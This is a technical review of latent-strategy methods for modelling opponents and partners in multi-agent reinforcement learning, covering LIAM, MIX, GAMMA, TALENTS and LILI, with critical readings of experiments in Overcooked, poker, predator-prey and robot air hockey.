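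Identifying the other agent accurately is not a reliable target either. In predator-prey, Papoudakis and Albrecht found that z from the local encoder carried more information about which opponent was playing than z from the encoder with full access (1.39 against 0.85 at the end of the episode, out of a possible 1.61), but the agent with full access earned higher returns against those opponents. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* found a similar mismatch in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. An encoder trained to tell players apart identified the right one 47.9% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the method of Grover and colleagues, but Grover's method predicted payoffs better.

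Two papers from May 2026 approach the choice differently. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes an architecture for agents that learn from a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop so that the agent can practise on imagined episodes. Such models usually treat a teammate's behaviour as part of the environment. Leroy-Stone splits the latent into two parts,

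z_t = [z_t^env, z_t^team].

One decoder reconstructs the ego agent's observation from the environment part, and another predicts the teammate's next action from the teammate part. The loss for the teammate part is

L = −Σ π(b) log π̂(b) + α · KL(q(z_t^team | h_t) ‖ p(z_t^team | h_(t−1), a_(t−1))),

where the sum runs over the teammate's possible actions b. The first term compares the predicted action probabilities π̂ with what the teammate did. The second discourages z_t^team from departing too far from what the model expected given its memory h and the action at the previous step. Leroy-Stone's aim is for the agent to imagine the same kitchen or maze with different teammates by sampling different values of z_t^team, and to train its policy on the results.

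Unlike LIAM, this design doesn't require the teammate's observations even in training, which makes it better suited to human partners, but the ego agent must still see the teammate's actions. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Leroy-Stone plans to test the design in Overcooked and other environments.

The loss may not separate teammate information from environment information as intended. It rewards the teammate part for predicting actions but does not stop the environment part from storing the same information. If the ego agent can see its teammate, the environment part has to encode the teammate's position to reconstruct the scene, and the easiest way to predict the next position may be to learn the teammate's habits. Sampling a new z_t^team would then change only some of the imagined teammate's behaviour. The next action is also a limited prediction target, because the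 same action can serve several purposes.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a single target. Their method, MIX, trains four recurrent encoders on the ego agent's own observations and actions. Each has a different target: the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a state of the game one or two steps ahead, or the ego agent's total reward over the next few steps. The encoders don't share parameters, so training one target can't interfere with another. A further network then combines their outputs:

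z_t = Σ w_k ⊙ e_k.

Here e_k is the output of encoder k after conversion to a common size, and ⊙ means that each feature has its own weight. Each feature's weights sum to 1 across the four encoders. The weighting network is trained together with the policy, so it can give more weight to the predictions that lead to higher reward in a particular game.

The reward target needed a different kind of training. Instead of having the decoder output a number, the researchers trained it to match each embedding with the reward total that actually followed, out of all the totals in a batch. This worked noticeably better than predicting the number directly. (Some methods also depart from the vector itself: *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) uses a heatmap of where the opponent is likely to go.)

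Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM, with two methods that predict either opponents' actions or future states, and with an agent with no opponent model. They used Kuhn poker, predator-prey, foraging and a football game against six opponents. MIX had the highest returns in football and in most versions of predator-prey and foraging, and its lead was larger when the opponents' policies were more varied. LIAM matched MIX in poker but did poorly in predator-prey and foraging, two of the games in which it had originally done well. The new tests used different opponents and a different learning algorithm, so LIAM's performance relative to other methods seems to depend considerably on the set-up.

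When each encoder was run alone, predicting future reward worked best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in poker. Predicting the opponent's observation worked best in poker, slightly better than MIX. This makes sense because the opponent's observation contains its hidden card, much as the partner's observation in double speaker-listener contains the ego agent's colour. Predicting actions was generally weak but competitive in football. Each target used alone did badly in at least one game. When MIX used all four, each encoder generally accounted for 10% to 45% of the influence on z.

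MIX didn't always help. In foraging, the method that predicts future states equalled MIX when the opponents were similar to one another, and slightly outperformed it against unseen opponents of that kind. In predator-prey, MIX only matched its best single encoder. MIX takes 5.18 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 2.73 for LIAM, although total training time rises only from 3.43 to 4.32 hours. A designer who already knows what is hidden in a game could probably get most of the benefit by picking one good target.

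As in Overcooked, higher returns in football don't necessarily mean that a model has learned to distinguish opponents. All six opponents run the same built-in program in every episode, so there are no differences in strategy to infer. MIX must be gaining from better predictions of how a familiar situation will develop. There is more direct evidence that MIX distinguishes opponents in the other three games, where a simple classifier could identify the opponent from its embeddings well above chance, and more accurately than from those of an untrained encoder of the same design.

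### Opponents that never change strategy

In every experiment in this section except the simulated company, the other agents' policies stay fixed while the ego agent learns. As in ad hoc teamwork, a fixed policy can still respond to the ego agent's actions. Tit-for-tat, which Papoudakis and Albrecht used in a small example, copies the other player's last move, and the partners in double speaker-listener go where the messages direct them. But the ego agent's actions in one episode don't affect which policy it meets in the next. Even the quiz game of He and colleagues, which drew on 3,610 human players, used recordings of when those people had buzzed, so the players couldn't adapt to a machine that had learned to buzz just before them.

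Kuhn poker shows what this leaves out. Suppose the ego agent holds the queen and passes, and the opponent then bets. The opponent holds either the king, with which it always bets, or the jack, with which it bluffs with probability η. Folding costs the ego agent 1. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its average result is

2(η − 1) / (η + 1),

which is better than −1 only if η is above one third. Against an opponent that bluffs 60% of the time, calling loses 0.5 on average and saves half of what folding would cost. In the MIX experiments η never moves, so an agent that has identified such an opponent can keep calling in every hand of the episode. A person whose bluffs kept failing would probably bluff less. If η fell to 10%, each call would lose about 1.64, and an agent trained only on fixed opponents would have had no chance to learn that its own calls could cause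 the change.

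## GAMMA and TALENTS: strategy spaces for working with unfamiliar partners

An encoder learns to distinguish only the kinds of partner in its training data, and LIAM trained with ten fixed policies in each game. One remedy is to train with more partners, which a latent strategy space can supply. A decoder that predicts a player's actions from z can also act as a player by carrying out the actions it predicts. Given a z that belongs to no recorded player, it acts as a new partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea in a method called GAMMA. TALENTS, from the following year, uses the latent space both to generate training partners and to recognise partners during play.

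### From a pool of partners to a space of them

Many earlier Overcooked agents trained with a fixed pool of simulated partners. Fictitious co-play (FCP) fills the pool with agents that each learned by playing with copies of themselves, and adds versions saved earlier in training to stand in for less skilled players. Maximum entropy population training (MEP) also rewards agents for acting differently from the rest of the pool. CoMeDi trains agents to do well with their own copies but badly with one another, with a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. Each method then trains a separate agent, the cooperator, to score as highly as possible with partners from the pool.

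GAMMA trains the cooperator with partners drawn from a generative model of the pool. Liang and colleagues recorded 100,000 games between members of a pool and trained a variational autoencoder on them. Here z is a vector of 16 numbers, and the decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the player's history so far. The loss has the same form as in Papoudakis and Albrecht's model, including a penalty for departing from the standard bell curve N(0, I). In GAMMA, this penalty also serves to keep the encodings of recorded players where the curve puts most of its probability, so a z drawn at random from the curve should usually decode to recognisable play.

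At the start of each training episode, GAMMA draws a new z, and the decoder plays the partner with that z until the episode ends. The cooperator's policy π maximises

J(π) = E[V(π, μ_z)], with z ∼ N(0, I),

where μ_z is the generated partner and V is the expected discounted reward of the pair. The cooperator never receives z. Its network has a memory, so it can still adjust to a partner during an episode, as recurrent agents can without any explicit partner model.

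The FCP pool in these experiments had 24 members, made up of eight agents each saved at three stages of training. A cooperator could learn a separate routine for each member, but it can't do that with generated partners because every z gives a slightly different one. Suppose one recorded cook always carries onions around the counter and another always passes them across. A z between the two may produce a cook who does some of each, which no cook in the pool did. Liang and colleagues plotted the latent space in two dimensions and found that generated partners spread over a wider area than the pool. The plot doesn't show that the additional partners play like people, so scores with real people are better evidence.

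Recorded human games can be used to shift the sampling toward typical human play. Liang and colleagues encoded a few dozen games, averaged the results to get a point z̄, and drew training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). They also used the games to adjust the autoencoder's weights. The new distribution is as wide as the old one, so the partners remain varied. A single average could represent people poorly if they fall into two distinct groups, since z̄ might then lie between the groups and match how few people play.

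Adjusting the weights with so little human data can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of tests with people, a version that adjusted the entire model scored 34.05 in the more complex of two kitchens, compared with 103.76 for a version that adjusted only the decoder. Keeping the adjusted model closer to the original largely fixed the problem in simulation.

### GAMMA with human partners

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play 60-second games with nine agents in random order. They used Counter Circuit and a new layout, Multi-Strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes to the same kind of kitchen. A cook who puts the wrong ingredient in the pot can ruin the soup, so the partner's intended soup matters more. The table gives the average team scores.

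| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, without GAMMA | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter, without GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26.24 | 57.87 | 34.35 | 65.36 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.87 | 72.17 | 27.11 | 34.72 |
| MEP pool | 76.19 | 81.10 | 64.02 | 88.30 |
| Human games only | 53.51 | 59.67 | 85.26 | 77.53 |
| MEP pool and human games | – | 91.11 | – | 93.09 |

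GAMMA improved on all three pools in both layouts, but in Counter Circuit the gain was smaller for better pools. With MEP it was about 5 points, a quarter of the reward for one soup, and not statistically significant (p = 0.639). Scores with CoMeDi were low in Multi-Strategy Counter because no agent in that pool had learned to use tomatoes, so the decoder couldn't produce a partner that did.

The fourth row compares GAMMA with a cooperator whose training partner imitates recorded human play. This older approach was the best baseline in Multi-Strategy Counter, and replacing the imitator with a generative model of the same human games lowered the score, though not significantly. Combining the MEP pool with human data gave the highest score in both layouts, but its lead over the imitation baseline in Multi-Strategy Counter was also not significant (p = 0.426). The paper's text reports gains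 of 60% and 43% over the best baselines, but the gains calculated from the scores in its table are about 20% and 9%.

Participants also rated each agent's ability to coordinate with them, from "very poor" to "very good". GAMMA agents trained on the FCP pool or on human games received better ratings than their counterparts without GAMMA, even in the one case where the GAMMA agent scored lower. Ratings are useful alongside scores because people can compensate for a bad partner by doing the work themselves. About half of the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked, and their scores rose as they played more games, so the humans were adapting too.

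Random sampling spends much of the training on partners that the cooperator already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, replaced it with a search. Their method, GOAT, freezes the decoder and trains a second network to choose the z with the highest regret,

V(μ_z, μ_z) − V(μ_z, π),

which is how much better the generated partner does with its own copy than with the cooperator. A partner that can't cook at all produces no regret and so gets no attention. When the researchers had the second network simply minimise the team's score, it settled on useless partners, including one that stood still in a corner.

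In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% more than GAMMA in Multi-Strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's or plain MEP's. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which GAMMA with human data significantly outscored MEP in the same kitchen.

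### TALENTS: recognising the type of partner

If the cooperator knew z, it could respond to each partner more precisely. Liang and colleagues gave it z as an input. The cooperator learned faster at first, but its performance fell with longer training, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the cooperator the group to which the partner's strategy belongs, which is coarser than z.

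TALENTS also starts with a variational autoencoder trained on games between simulated agents. Its decoder predicts a sequence of high-level actions, such as "pick up a plate", so z has to capture longer-term habits. The K-means algorithm then divides the encoded games into K clusters by distance, without human labels. TALENTS chooses K by silhouette analysis, which scores how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the next nearest one.

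For each training episode, TALENTS picks a cluster, draws a z from it and has the decoder play the partner, choosing more often the clusters with which the cooperator does badly. The cooperator's network gives every available action a score, and TALENTS adds a learned bias for the current cluster c before converting the scores to probabilities:

π(a | o, c) = softmax(f(o) + b_c),

where o is the cooperator's observation, f(o) is the list of scores and b_c is the list of biases. With a partner who washes the plates, for example, the bias could make the cooperator less likely to go to the sink.

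During play with a new partner, nobody supplies the cluster. TALENTS could encode the partner's recent actions, but human play may differ enough from the training data to give a misleading z. Instead, it uses the decoder to predict the partner's next action once for each cluster and shifts weight towards the clusters that predict well. The method is a version of the fixed-share algorithm. If cluster c has weight w_c and gave probability p_c to the action that the partner then took, the update is

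w̃_c = w_c · p_c^η / Σ_j w_j · p_j^η,

w_c(new) = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α / K.

With η = 1, the first line is Bayes' rule, which Lim and colleagues' planner applied to subtasks. A smaller η gives each action less influence. The second line shares a fraction α of the total weight equally among all clusters, so no cluster's weight falls too low to recover. The cooperator then acts on the cluster with the most weight.

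*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on TALENTS, lists η = 0.2 and α = 0.4. Suppose the partner picks up an onion and there are only two clusters, cooks who mostly fetch ingredients and cooks who mostly serve.

| | Fetches ingredients | Serves |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Probability given to picking up an onion | 0.9 | 0.4 |
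| That probability to the power 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.833 |
| Weight after the first line | 0.540 | 0.460 |
| Weight after sharing | 0.524 | 0.476 |

After ten such actions, the weight on "fetches ingredients" levels off at about 0.56. If the partner then switches to serving, and the probabilities are reversed, "serves" takes the lead after two actions. Without sharing, the weight after ten actions would be 0.84, and the lead would change only at the eleventh contrary action. However, this faster response also means that two uncharacteristic actions from a partner who hasn't changed strategy can mislead the cooperator.

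Li and colleagues tested sharing by replacing the partner halfway through an episode. The version without sharing stayed committed to the first partner's cluster and earned less in the second half. They also cite a mathematical guarantee for fixed-share and conclude that, with a new kind of partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the most similar known strategy. This goes further than the guarantee, which only limits errors in predicting the partner's actions. A small prediction error can still reduce the number of soups delivered. The guarantee also assumes the best choice of α, which would be roughly 1/2,400 for a partner who changes strategy once in a 2,400-step game.

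### How much TALENTS gains

Li and colleagues used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations, orders that expire and dishes that can burn. They compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with a plain best-response agent trained directly with the pool. The test partners were 12 new simulated agents with various preferences, such as washing dishes. The table gives average scores over three training pools.

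| Layout | Best response to the pool | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 387 | 418 | 461 |
| Hallway | 232 | 377 | 688 |
| Ring | 90 | 454 | 547 |
| Forced Coordination | 70 | 41 | 28 |
| All four layouts | 195 | 323 | 431 |

The simplest method performed best in Forced Coordination, a layout where neither cook can finish a soup alone. If a generated partner plays badly there, the cooperator gets almost no reward to learn from, and TALENTS then selects that partner more often because the results are bad.

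The size of the gain elsewhere depends on the baseline. In the longer paper's experiments, the best-response agent's score in Ring ranged from 289 to 640, depending on its training pool. The most varied pool gave the highest score, close to the 648 that TALENTS reached. A preliminary comparison in the same paper included E3T, which needs no pool. E3T trains with a partner that is part copy of itself and part random, and it learns to predict its partner's actions. It averaged 549 and TALENTS averaged 606, with standard errors of 25 and 28, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

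Grouping partners can help a lot, but only with the right number of clusters. In the Open layout, TALENTS scored 651 with a single cluster, which treats all partners alike, and 866 with 11 clusters, the number indicated by silhouette analysis. With 4 or 16 clusters, it did no better than with one.

In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games in one of three layouts, one game with each agent. TALENTS achieved significantly higher team scores than both baselines, although the papers show the averages only in a chart. Participants also rated TALENTS significantly higher than the best-response agent for fluency and trust, but the papers report no such advantage over GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests suggest that 86 people remained in the score analysis and 64 in the ratings analysis.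 No one played with a version of TALENTS that had stopped updating its guess about its partner, so the study can't separate the benefit of recognising partners from that of better training.

### Evidence from 2026

A human study by a separate group was less favourable to GAMMA. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested it with 10 people who each played with an agent and 10 pairs who each shared an agent. In the two-player Pipeline layout, where getting onions to a pot takes a long chain of coordinated steps, teams with GAMMA averaged 173.7, compared with 217.0 for MEP, the method on which that GAMMA agent was built. In three-player Forced Coordination, GAMMA scored 423.0 and MEP 435.1. Sheng and Paleja didn't test these differences for significance, and the groups were small. With partners controlled by a language model, GAMMA scored higher than MEP, 158.6 to 133.7.

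Sheng and Paleja's own method, IBTS, significantly outscored GAMMA in both of those layouts, with 251.4 and 479.1. Its policy receives a running summary of which of five training teams the current play resembles, so the result somewhat supports TALENTS' approach of tracking the partner. But IBTS also adds training rewards for moves that prompt a teammate to follow up, which may account for the gain. Sheng and Paleja left TALENTS out of the comparison because its high-level actions would have given it extra knowledge of the task. Those actions probably also make partners easier to recognise, since "pick up a plate" reveals more about a partner than a step to the left.

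Recent work still uses fixed partner pools. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 self-play partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used only six, each saved at several stages of training, but trained their agent, CECP, in thousands of generated kitchen layouts. CECP learned to predict the next state from a latent summary that its policy also used. With 73 human participants in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it outscored FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, although those agents had trained in the test kitchens and CECP had not.

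CECP's pool scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, below MEP's 0.34 and CoMeDi's 0.43. Its success therefore can't come from a wider range of partners alone, which fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause much of the difficulty in Overcooked. CECP's summary contained some information about the partner, mainly its skill level. Zhang and colleagues didn't include GAMMA or TALENTS in the comparison, so it remains unclear how much generated partners would help once the kitchens vary.

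## LILI: predicting and influencing another agent's next strategy

Xie and colleagues designed LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent) for repeated games with the same opponent or teammate, that changes strategy depending on what happened in the last game. GAMMA and TALENTS instead train with a new partner in every game, so nothing the cooperator does in one game affects the partner it meets in the next. The researchers tested LILI in four simulated tasks and in air hockey between two robot arms.

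The hockey opponent aims away from the spot where the learner last blocked. A learner that recognizes this pattern can move to the right place before the shot arrives. It can also choose where to block now so that the next shot comes to the side where a block is worth more.

### Predicting the next strategy from the last interaction

LILI's encoder E reads the record of one interaction and outputs the strategy that it predicts the other agent will follow in the next:

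z^(i+1) = E(τ^i).

The record τ^i holds only the ego agent's own states, actions and rewards. Under the strategy dynamics f, the next strategy depends on both τ^i and the current strategy, z^i. Xie and colleagues leave z^i out of the encoder's input because it can often be inferred from τ^i.

In the Point Mass task, for example, the ego agent moves around a plane and must reach a target it can't see. Its reward falls as it gets farther from the target, so the rewards at three positions that aren't in a straight line are enough to locate the target. Between interactions, the target moves one step around a circle, in a direction that depends on whether the agent finished inside or outside the circle. The agent's final position is also in τ^i, so a network can use τ^i to work out both where the target was and where it will be next.

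The training signal comes from the decoder, which takes z together with the state and action at one step of the next interaction and outputs a probability distribution over the state and reward that follow. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

Σ_i Σ_t log p(s^i_(t+1), r^i_t | s^i_t, a^i_t, z^i), with z^i = E(τ^(i−1)),

where i runs from the second interaction to the last and t runs over the steps within each interaction. The first interaction drops out because it has no predecessor to encode. The total rises when the decoder gives more probability to what actually happened, which in Point Mass requires z to indicate where the target is. Xie and colleagues used a z of eight numbers.

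Unlike LIAM, LILI doesn't need the other agent's observations and actions during training. However, it needs the ego agent's rewards even after training, because the encoder takes them as input before every new interaction. Rewards are easy to obtain in a game that keeps score, but harder for a household robot whose reward depends on whether people are satisfied. LILI also keeps z fixed until the interaction ends, so it can't correct a wrong prediction partway through, as LIAM can.

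### Soft actor-critic

To learn how to act on z, LILI uses soft actor-critic, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that also serves as the main baseline in the experiments. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe its aim as succeeding at a task while acting as randomly as possible. The policy maximises

E[ Σ_t r_t + α · H(π(· | s_t)) ],

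where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and the temperature α sets how much that randomness counts relative to reward.

The algorithm trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy, and each update moves it towards choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If two actions have values of 1 and 0, the actor should choose the better one 73% of the time when α = 1 and more than 99% of the time when α = 0.2. The remaining randomness keeps the agent trying alternatives while it learns.

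Soft actor-critic can also learn from experience that older versions of the policy collected, which matters for robot arms because they collect experience slowly. LILI therefore stores every interaction and samples pairs of consecutive ones. It uses each pair to update the critic, the actor, the encoder and the decoder, then encodes the newest interaction to get z for the next one. For the first interaction, z is a vector of zeros.

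Both the actor and the critic take z as an extra input. Unlike in LIAM, the critic's error is also used to train the encoder, so z contains information that helps estimate the ego agent's returns as well as information that helps the decoder.

LILI has to learn simultaneously what the strategies are, how one leads to another, and how to respond to each. Wang, Shih and colleagues argue in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) that this can take an impractical amount of data.

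### How influence arises without a reward for it

What makes LILI influence the other agent is the return that its policy maximises:

Σ_i γ^i · E[ Σ_t R(s_t, z^i) ].

The inner sum is the reward from one interaction, and the outer sum adds up all interactions, with each one counting γ times as much as the one before. The actions in interaction i affect z^(i+1), which affects later rewards, so the policy that maximises the sum will take account of this effect, even though the formula has no separate term for changing the other agent's behaviour.

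In air hockey, for example, the learner can block a puck with the left or right part of its paddle and earn the same reward for that shot. After a shot down the middle, one choice leads the opponent to aim left next and the other leads it to aim right. If blocks on the left earn more reward, the stored interactions will contain higher rewards after the choice that leads the opponent to aim left. The critic then assigns that choice a higher value, and the actor learns to prefer it. LILI learns the value of influence from what followed similar actions in the past, and never uses the encoder to simulate the consequences of a plan.

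Xie and colleagues also trained a "no influence" variant, which differs from LILI only in that its policy maximises the return from the current interaction. It uses the same encoder and decoder, so it can anticipate the other agent's strategy equally well. In the hockey example, its objective does not favour either part of the paddle. Comparing it with LILI therefore separates the benefit of influence from that of prediction.

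### Trapping a hidden target

In Point Mass, each interaction lasts 50 steps. The target then moves 0.2 radians around the circle, clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside. A full lap takes about 31 interactions. The agent always starts from the same place, which is closer to some parts of the circle than to others.

Plain soft actor-critic has no information about where the target is, so it learns to go to the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every possible position. Because the centre is inside the circle, the target moves clockwise after every interaction. The agent cannot use this regular pattern because its policy receives no information about earlier interactions.

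The no-influence variant predicts the target's position and goes straight to it. It finishes close to the circle without aiming for a particular side. As a result, the target wanders, and the agent often has to travel far to reach it.

Full LILI overshoots the target slightly in one interaction and stops slightly short in another, so the target moves back and forth near the agent's starting point. Stanford AI Lab's account of the work describes this as trapping the target at the top of the circle. The agent loses a little reward by not finishing exactly on the target but avoids a much larger loss by never having to travel far.

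LILI's final reward was −0.72, compared with −5.05 for soft actor-critic and −0.54 for an oracle that could see the target. LILI closed 96% of the gap between soft actor-critic and the oracle. Much of that improvement may come from prediction alone. Xie and colleagues report that LILI got a higher reward than the no-influence variant, but they show the difference only as a pair of learning curves.

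### Noise and longer memories

A target that always moves by exactly 0.2 radians is much more regular than a person. Xie and colleagues made the target less regular in two ways. First, they added random noise to the size of each step. Second, they made the direction depend on where the agent had finished in most of the last N interactions, and gave the encoder all N records as input. The table shows the final reward in each case, averaged over three training runs.

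| Noise, as a share of the average step | Final reward | Past interactions that affect the target | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.72 | 1 | −0.72 |
| 0.2 | −0.86 | 3 | −0.90 |
| 0.4 | −1.04 | 5 | −1.74 |
| 0.6 | −1.19 | 7 | −3.23 |
| 0.8 | −1.73 | 9 | −3.05 |
| 1.0 | −1.72 | 11 | −4.49 |

LILI performs well even when the target's movement is noisy. At the highest noise level, the standard deviation of the target's step equals the average step size, so the target moves the wrong way about 16% of the time. LILI's performance is still far closer to the oracle's than to soft actor-critic's.

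Longer memories reduce LILI's reward much more. With N = 11, LILI scores −4.49, not far from soft actor-critic's −5.16 in these tests, and the three runs varied enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The target is no harder to hold in place when N is large. All the values of N are odd, so an agent that alternates between finishing inside and outside always has a majority of one on the side where it finished most recently. The target therefore steps back and forth exactly as it does with N = 1. But this strategy is harder to discover when N is large. With N = 11, an agent that has finished inside the circle 11 times in a row has to finish outside six times before the target changes direction, and until then its new behaviour seems to have no effect. The encoder also has to find the relevant facts in 11 records instead of one.

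Xie and colleagues expect N to be small for people, who have limited memory and attention. That is plausible for a fast game, but they didn't test it. A driver might well remember a dangerous car for longer than 11 encounters.

### Air hockey

The hockey experiment used two real robot arms, one shooting and the other learning to block. The learner could see its own position and how far the puck had travelled along the table, but not whether the puck was heading left, right or down the middle, so it had to predict where to block. Each block earned 1 point, plus a bonus point if it was on the left, and the learner lost points for its sideways distance from the puck.

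An arm that moved at random blocked 18% of shots. Soft actor-critic learned to cover one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%.

LILI also drew more shots to the left, the bonus side. The striker aimed left, middle and right equally often against the no-influence variant, but 41% of its last 200 shots against full LILI went left, mostly because it alternated between left and middle. LILI averaged a reward of 1.15 per shot, compared with 1.0 for the no-influence variant.

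The increase from 33% to 41% looks small partly because the striker's programmed rule limits how large it could be. Under this rule, the striker's next aim depends on its last aim and on which side of the paddle's centre the puck arrived.

| Last aim | Next aim if the puck arrived left of centre | Next aim if it arrived right of centre |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | Right |
| Middle | Left | Right |
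| Right | Middle | Left |

The striker never aims at the same place twice in a row, so at most 50% of its shots can go left. With LILI, the share of shots that went left was a little under halfway between an even spread and that maximum.

The table also shows that the learner does best by always finishing on the same side of the puck. If it always finishes slightly to the right, the striker alternates between left and middle, and if it always finishes slightly to the left, the striker alternates between left and right. Either habit brings 50% of shots to the bonus side. The first requires less movement between shots, which may be why LILI settled on it. A learner that finished to the right with a constant probability of about 85% after every shot would produce the observed 41%.

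The limit on how often the striker shoots left also limits the reward. Ignoring the distance penalty, a perfect blocker earns 1.33 points per shot when shots are evenly spread and 1.5 when half go left, so influencing the striker's aim can add at most 0.17. LILI's measured advantage was 0.15, but at a 91% block rate, the increase in left shots from 33% to 41% accounts for only about 0.07. The rest must come from something else, such as more reliable blocking, shorter movements or chance. Xie and colleagues report a margin of 0.05 for each average reward. If these margins are standard errors, the 0.15 advantage is about twice its own standard error, so the change in aim is better evidence of influence than the change in reward.

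The gap in block rates, 91% against 44%, also overstates how much a good model is worth in this game. Under the striker's rule, a paddle kept just to the left of where the left-hand shots arrive would make the striker alternate between left and right. The paddle would miss half the shots, but every block would earn the bonus, for an average of 1 point per shot before the distance penalty. This strategy corresponds to always playing A in the earlier invented example, and it needs no model of the striker.

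### When influence makes a difference

In the other three tasks, LILI did no better than its no-influence variant. The table shows why.

| Task | What the other agent does next | Are some of its strategies better for the ego agent? | Did influence raise reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | Moves one step, depending on where the ego agent finished | Yes, those near the start | Yes |
| Air hockey | Aims away from the last block | Yes, shots to the left | Yes |
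| Lunar Lander | Alternates between two landing sites | No | No |
| Driving, simple simulator | Takes the lane that the ego agent last used | No | No |
| Driving, realistic simulator | Takes the lane that the ego agent last used | No | No |

Influence helps the ego agent only if the other agent's strategy depends on what the ego agent does and some of the other agent's strategies are better for the ego agent than others. In Lunar Lander, the landing site changes on a fixed schedule, so influence is impossible. In the driving tasks, the ego agent's choice of lane determines the other car's next lane, so influence is unavoidable, but it has no value because passing on the left is worth as much as passing on the right.

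Making the other agent more predictable could help little in these tasks, because the no-influence variant eventually predicted it almost perfectly. The closest to an exception was the realistic driving simulator, where a crash ended the interaction early. The no-influence variant had learned to alternate between lanes, but after a crash it often lost track of which lane came next and failed many times in a row. An interaction cut short by a crash probably gives the encoder too little information to recover.

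The simulations provide good evidence that information from the last interaction is valuable, but weaker evidence that the agent needs a latent strategy to use it. In the driving tasks, an agent that remembered which lane it last used could always choose another. Soft actor-critic had no such memory, which limited its success rate to about 50%.

Xie and colleagues included two baselines that infer hidden variables. One, LILAC, assumes that the other agent's strategy changes over time but doesn't respond to the ego agent. In Point Mass this assumption is false, and LILAC went to the centre of the circle, as soft actor-critic did. In Lunar Lander the assumption is true, yet LILAC did no better than soft actor-critic. Xie and colleagues suggest that LILAC may be difficult to train. If so, its poor results in the other tasks don't show that LILI succeeded because it models the ego agent's influence.

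### One human opponent

Xie and colleagues planned to have at least ten people play air hockey against LILI, but pandemic restrictions kept them out of the laboratory until June 2020. They ran only a pilot with one expert player, who practised for 10 minutes and then took 40 shots at each of two trained agents. The no-influence variant blocked 29 shots and soft actor-critic blocked 18.

Luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large, at least for this player. According to Stanford AI Lab, the player followed the robot striker's pattern of aiming away from the last block. The test therefore measured whether a policy trained against a precise machine could handle imprecise human shots, not whether LILI could learn a strategy that a person had come up with.

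Full LILI wasn't ready to be tested against people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and it missed too often when a human's shot was slightly off. This weakness is linked to how LILI influenced the robot striker, since it had to meet the puck off-centre every time to keep the striker alternating between left and middle. The robot shot precisely enough that blocking at the very edge still worked. Xie and colleagues expected that training against a noisier robot would fix the problem. The experiments show influence over programmed opponents only, and tests with people came later, with a successor called RILI.

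### Later tests in harder settings

Other researchers have since used LILI as a baseline for their own methods. Such comparisons tend to favour the new method and often test the old one in a setting it wasn't designed for, but they still help show which of LILI's assumptions matter most.

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) tests the assumption that the other agent always reacts in the same way. In its version of Point Mass, the target has four rules for moving and a 1% chance of switching between them after each interaction. Two rules respond to the agent's final position and two ignore it. LILI's reward ended up closer to soft actor-critic's than to the oracle's, and LILI no longer trapped the target. In a harder version, the target drew a new step size at random whenever it switched, and LILI did about as well as an agent that always goes to the centre.

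This failure occurs because the encoder's input is the record of one interaction, which shows where the target is but not how far it moved to get there. If the target follows a single fixed rule, the encoder's weights can store the step size. When the step size varies, the encoder would need at least two consecutive records to work it out. The stored interactions are also inconsistent, since the same final position leads to different next positions under different rules.

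*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) examines the discounted return. One of its games is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. The ego agent prefers Bach. The other player is a simple reinforcement learner that initially prefers Stravinsky. If the ego agent keeps choosing Bach, it earns nothing until the other player switches to Bach, and 2 per round after that.

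Suppose that going along with Stravinsky is worth 1 per round and that the other player takes k rounds to change. Insisting on Bach is then worth 2γ^k / (1 − γ), compared with 1 / (1 − γ) for giving in, so it is the better choice only if

γ^k > ½.

With γ = 0.95, the ego agent should give in if the other player needs more than 13 rounds. With γ = 0.99, this limit rises to 68 rounds.

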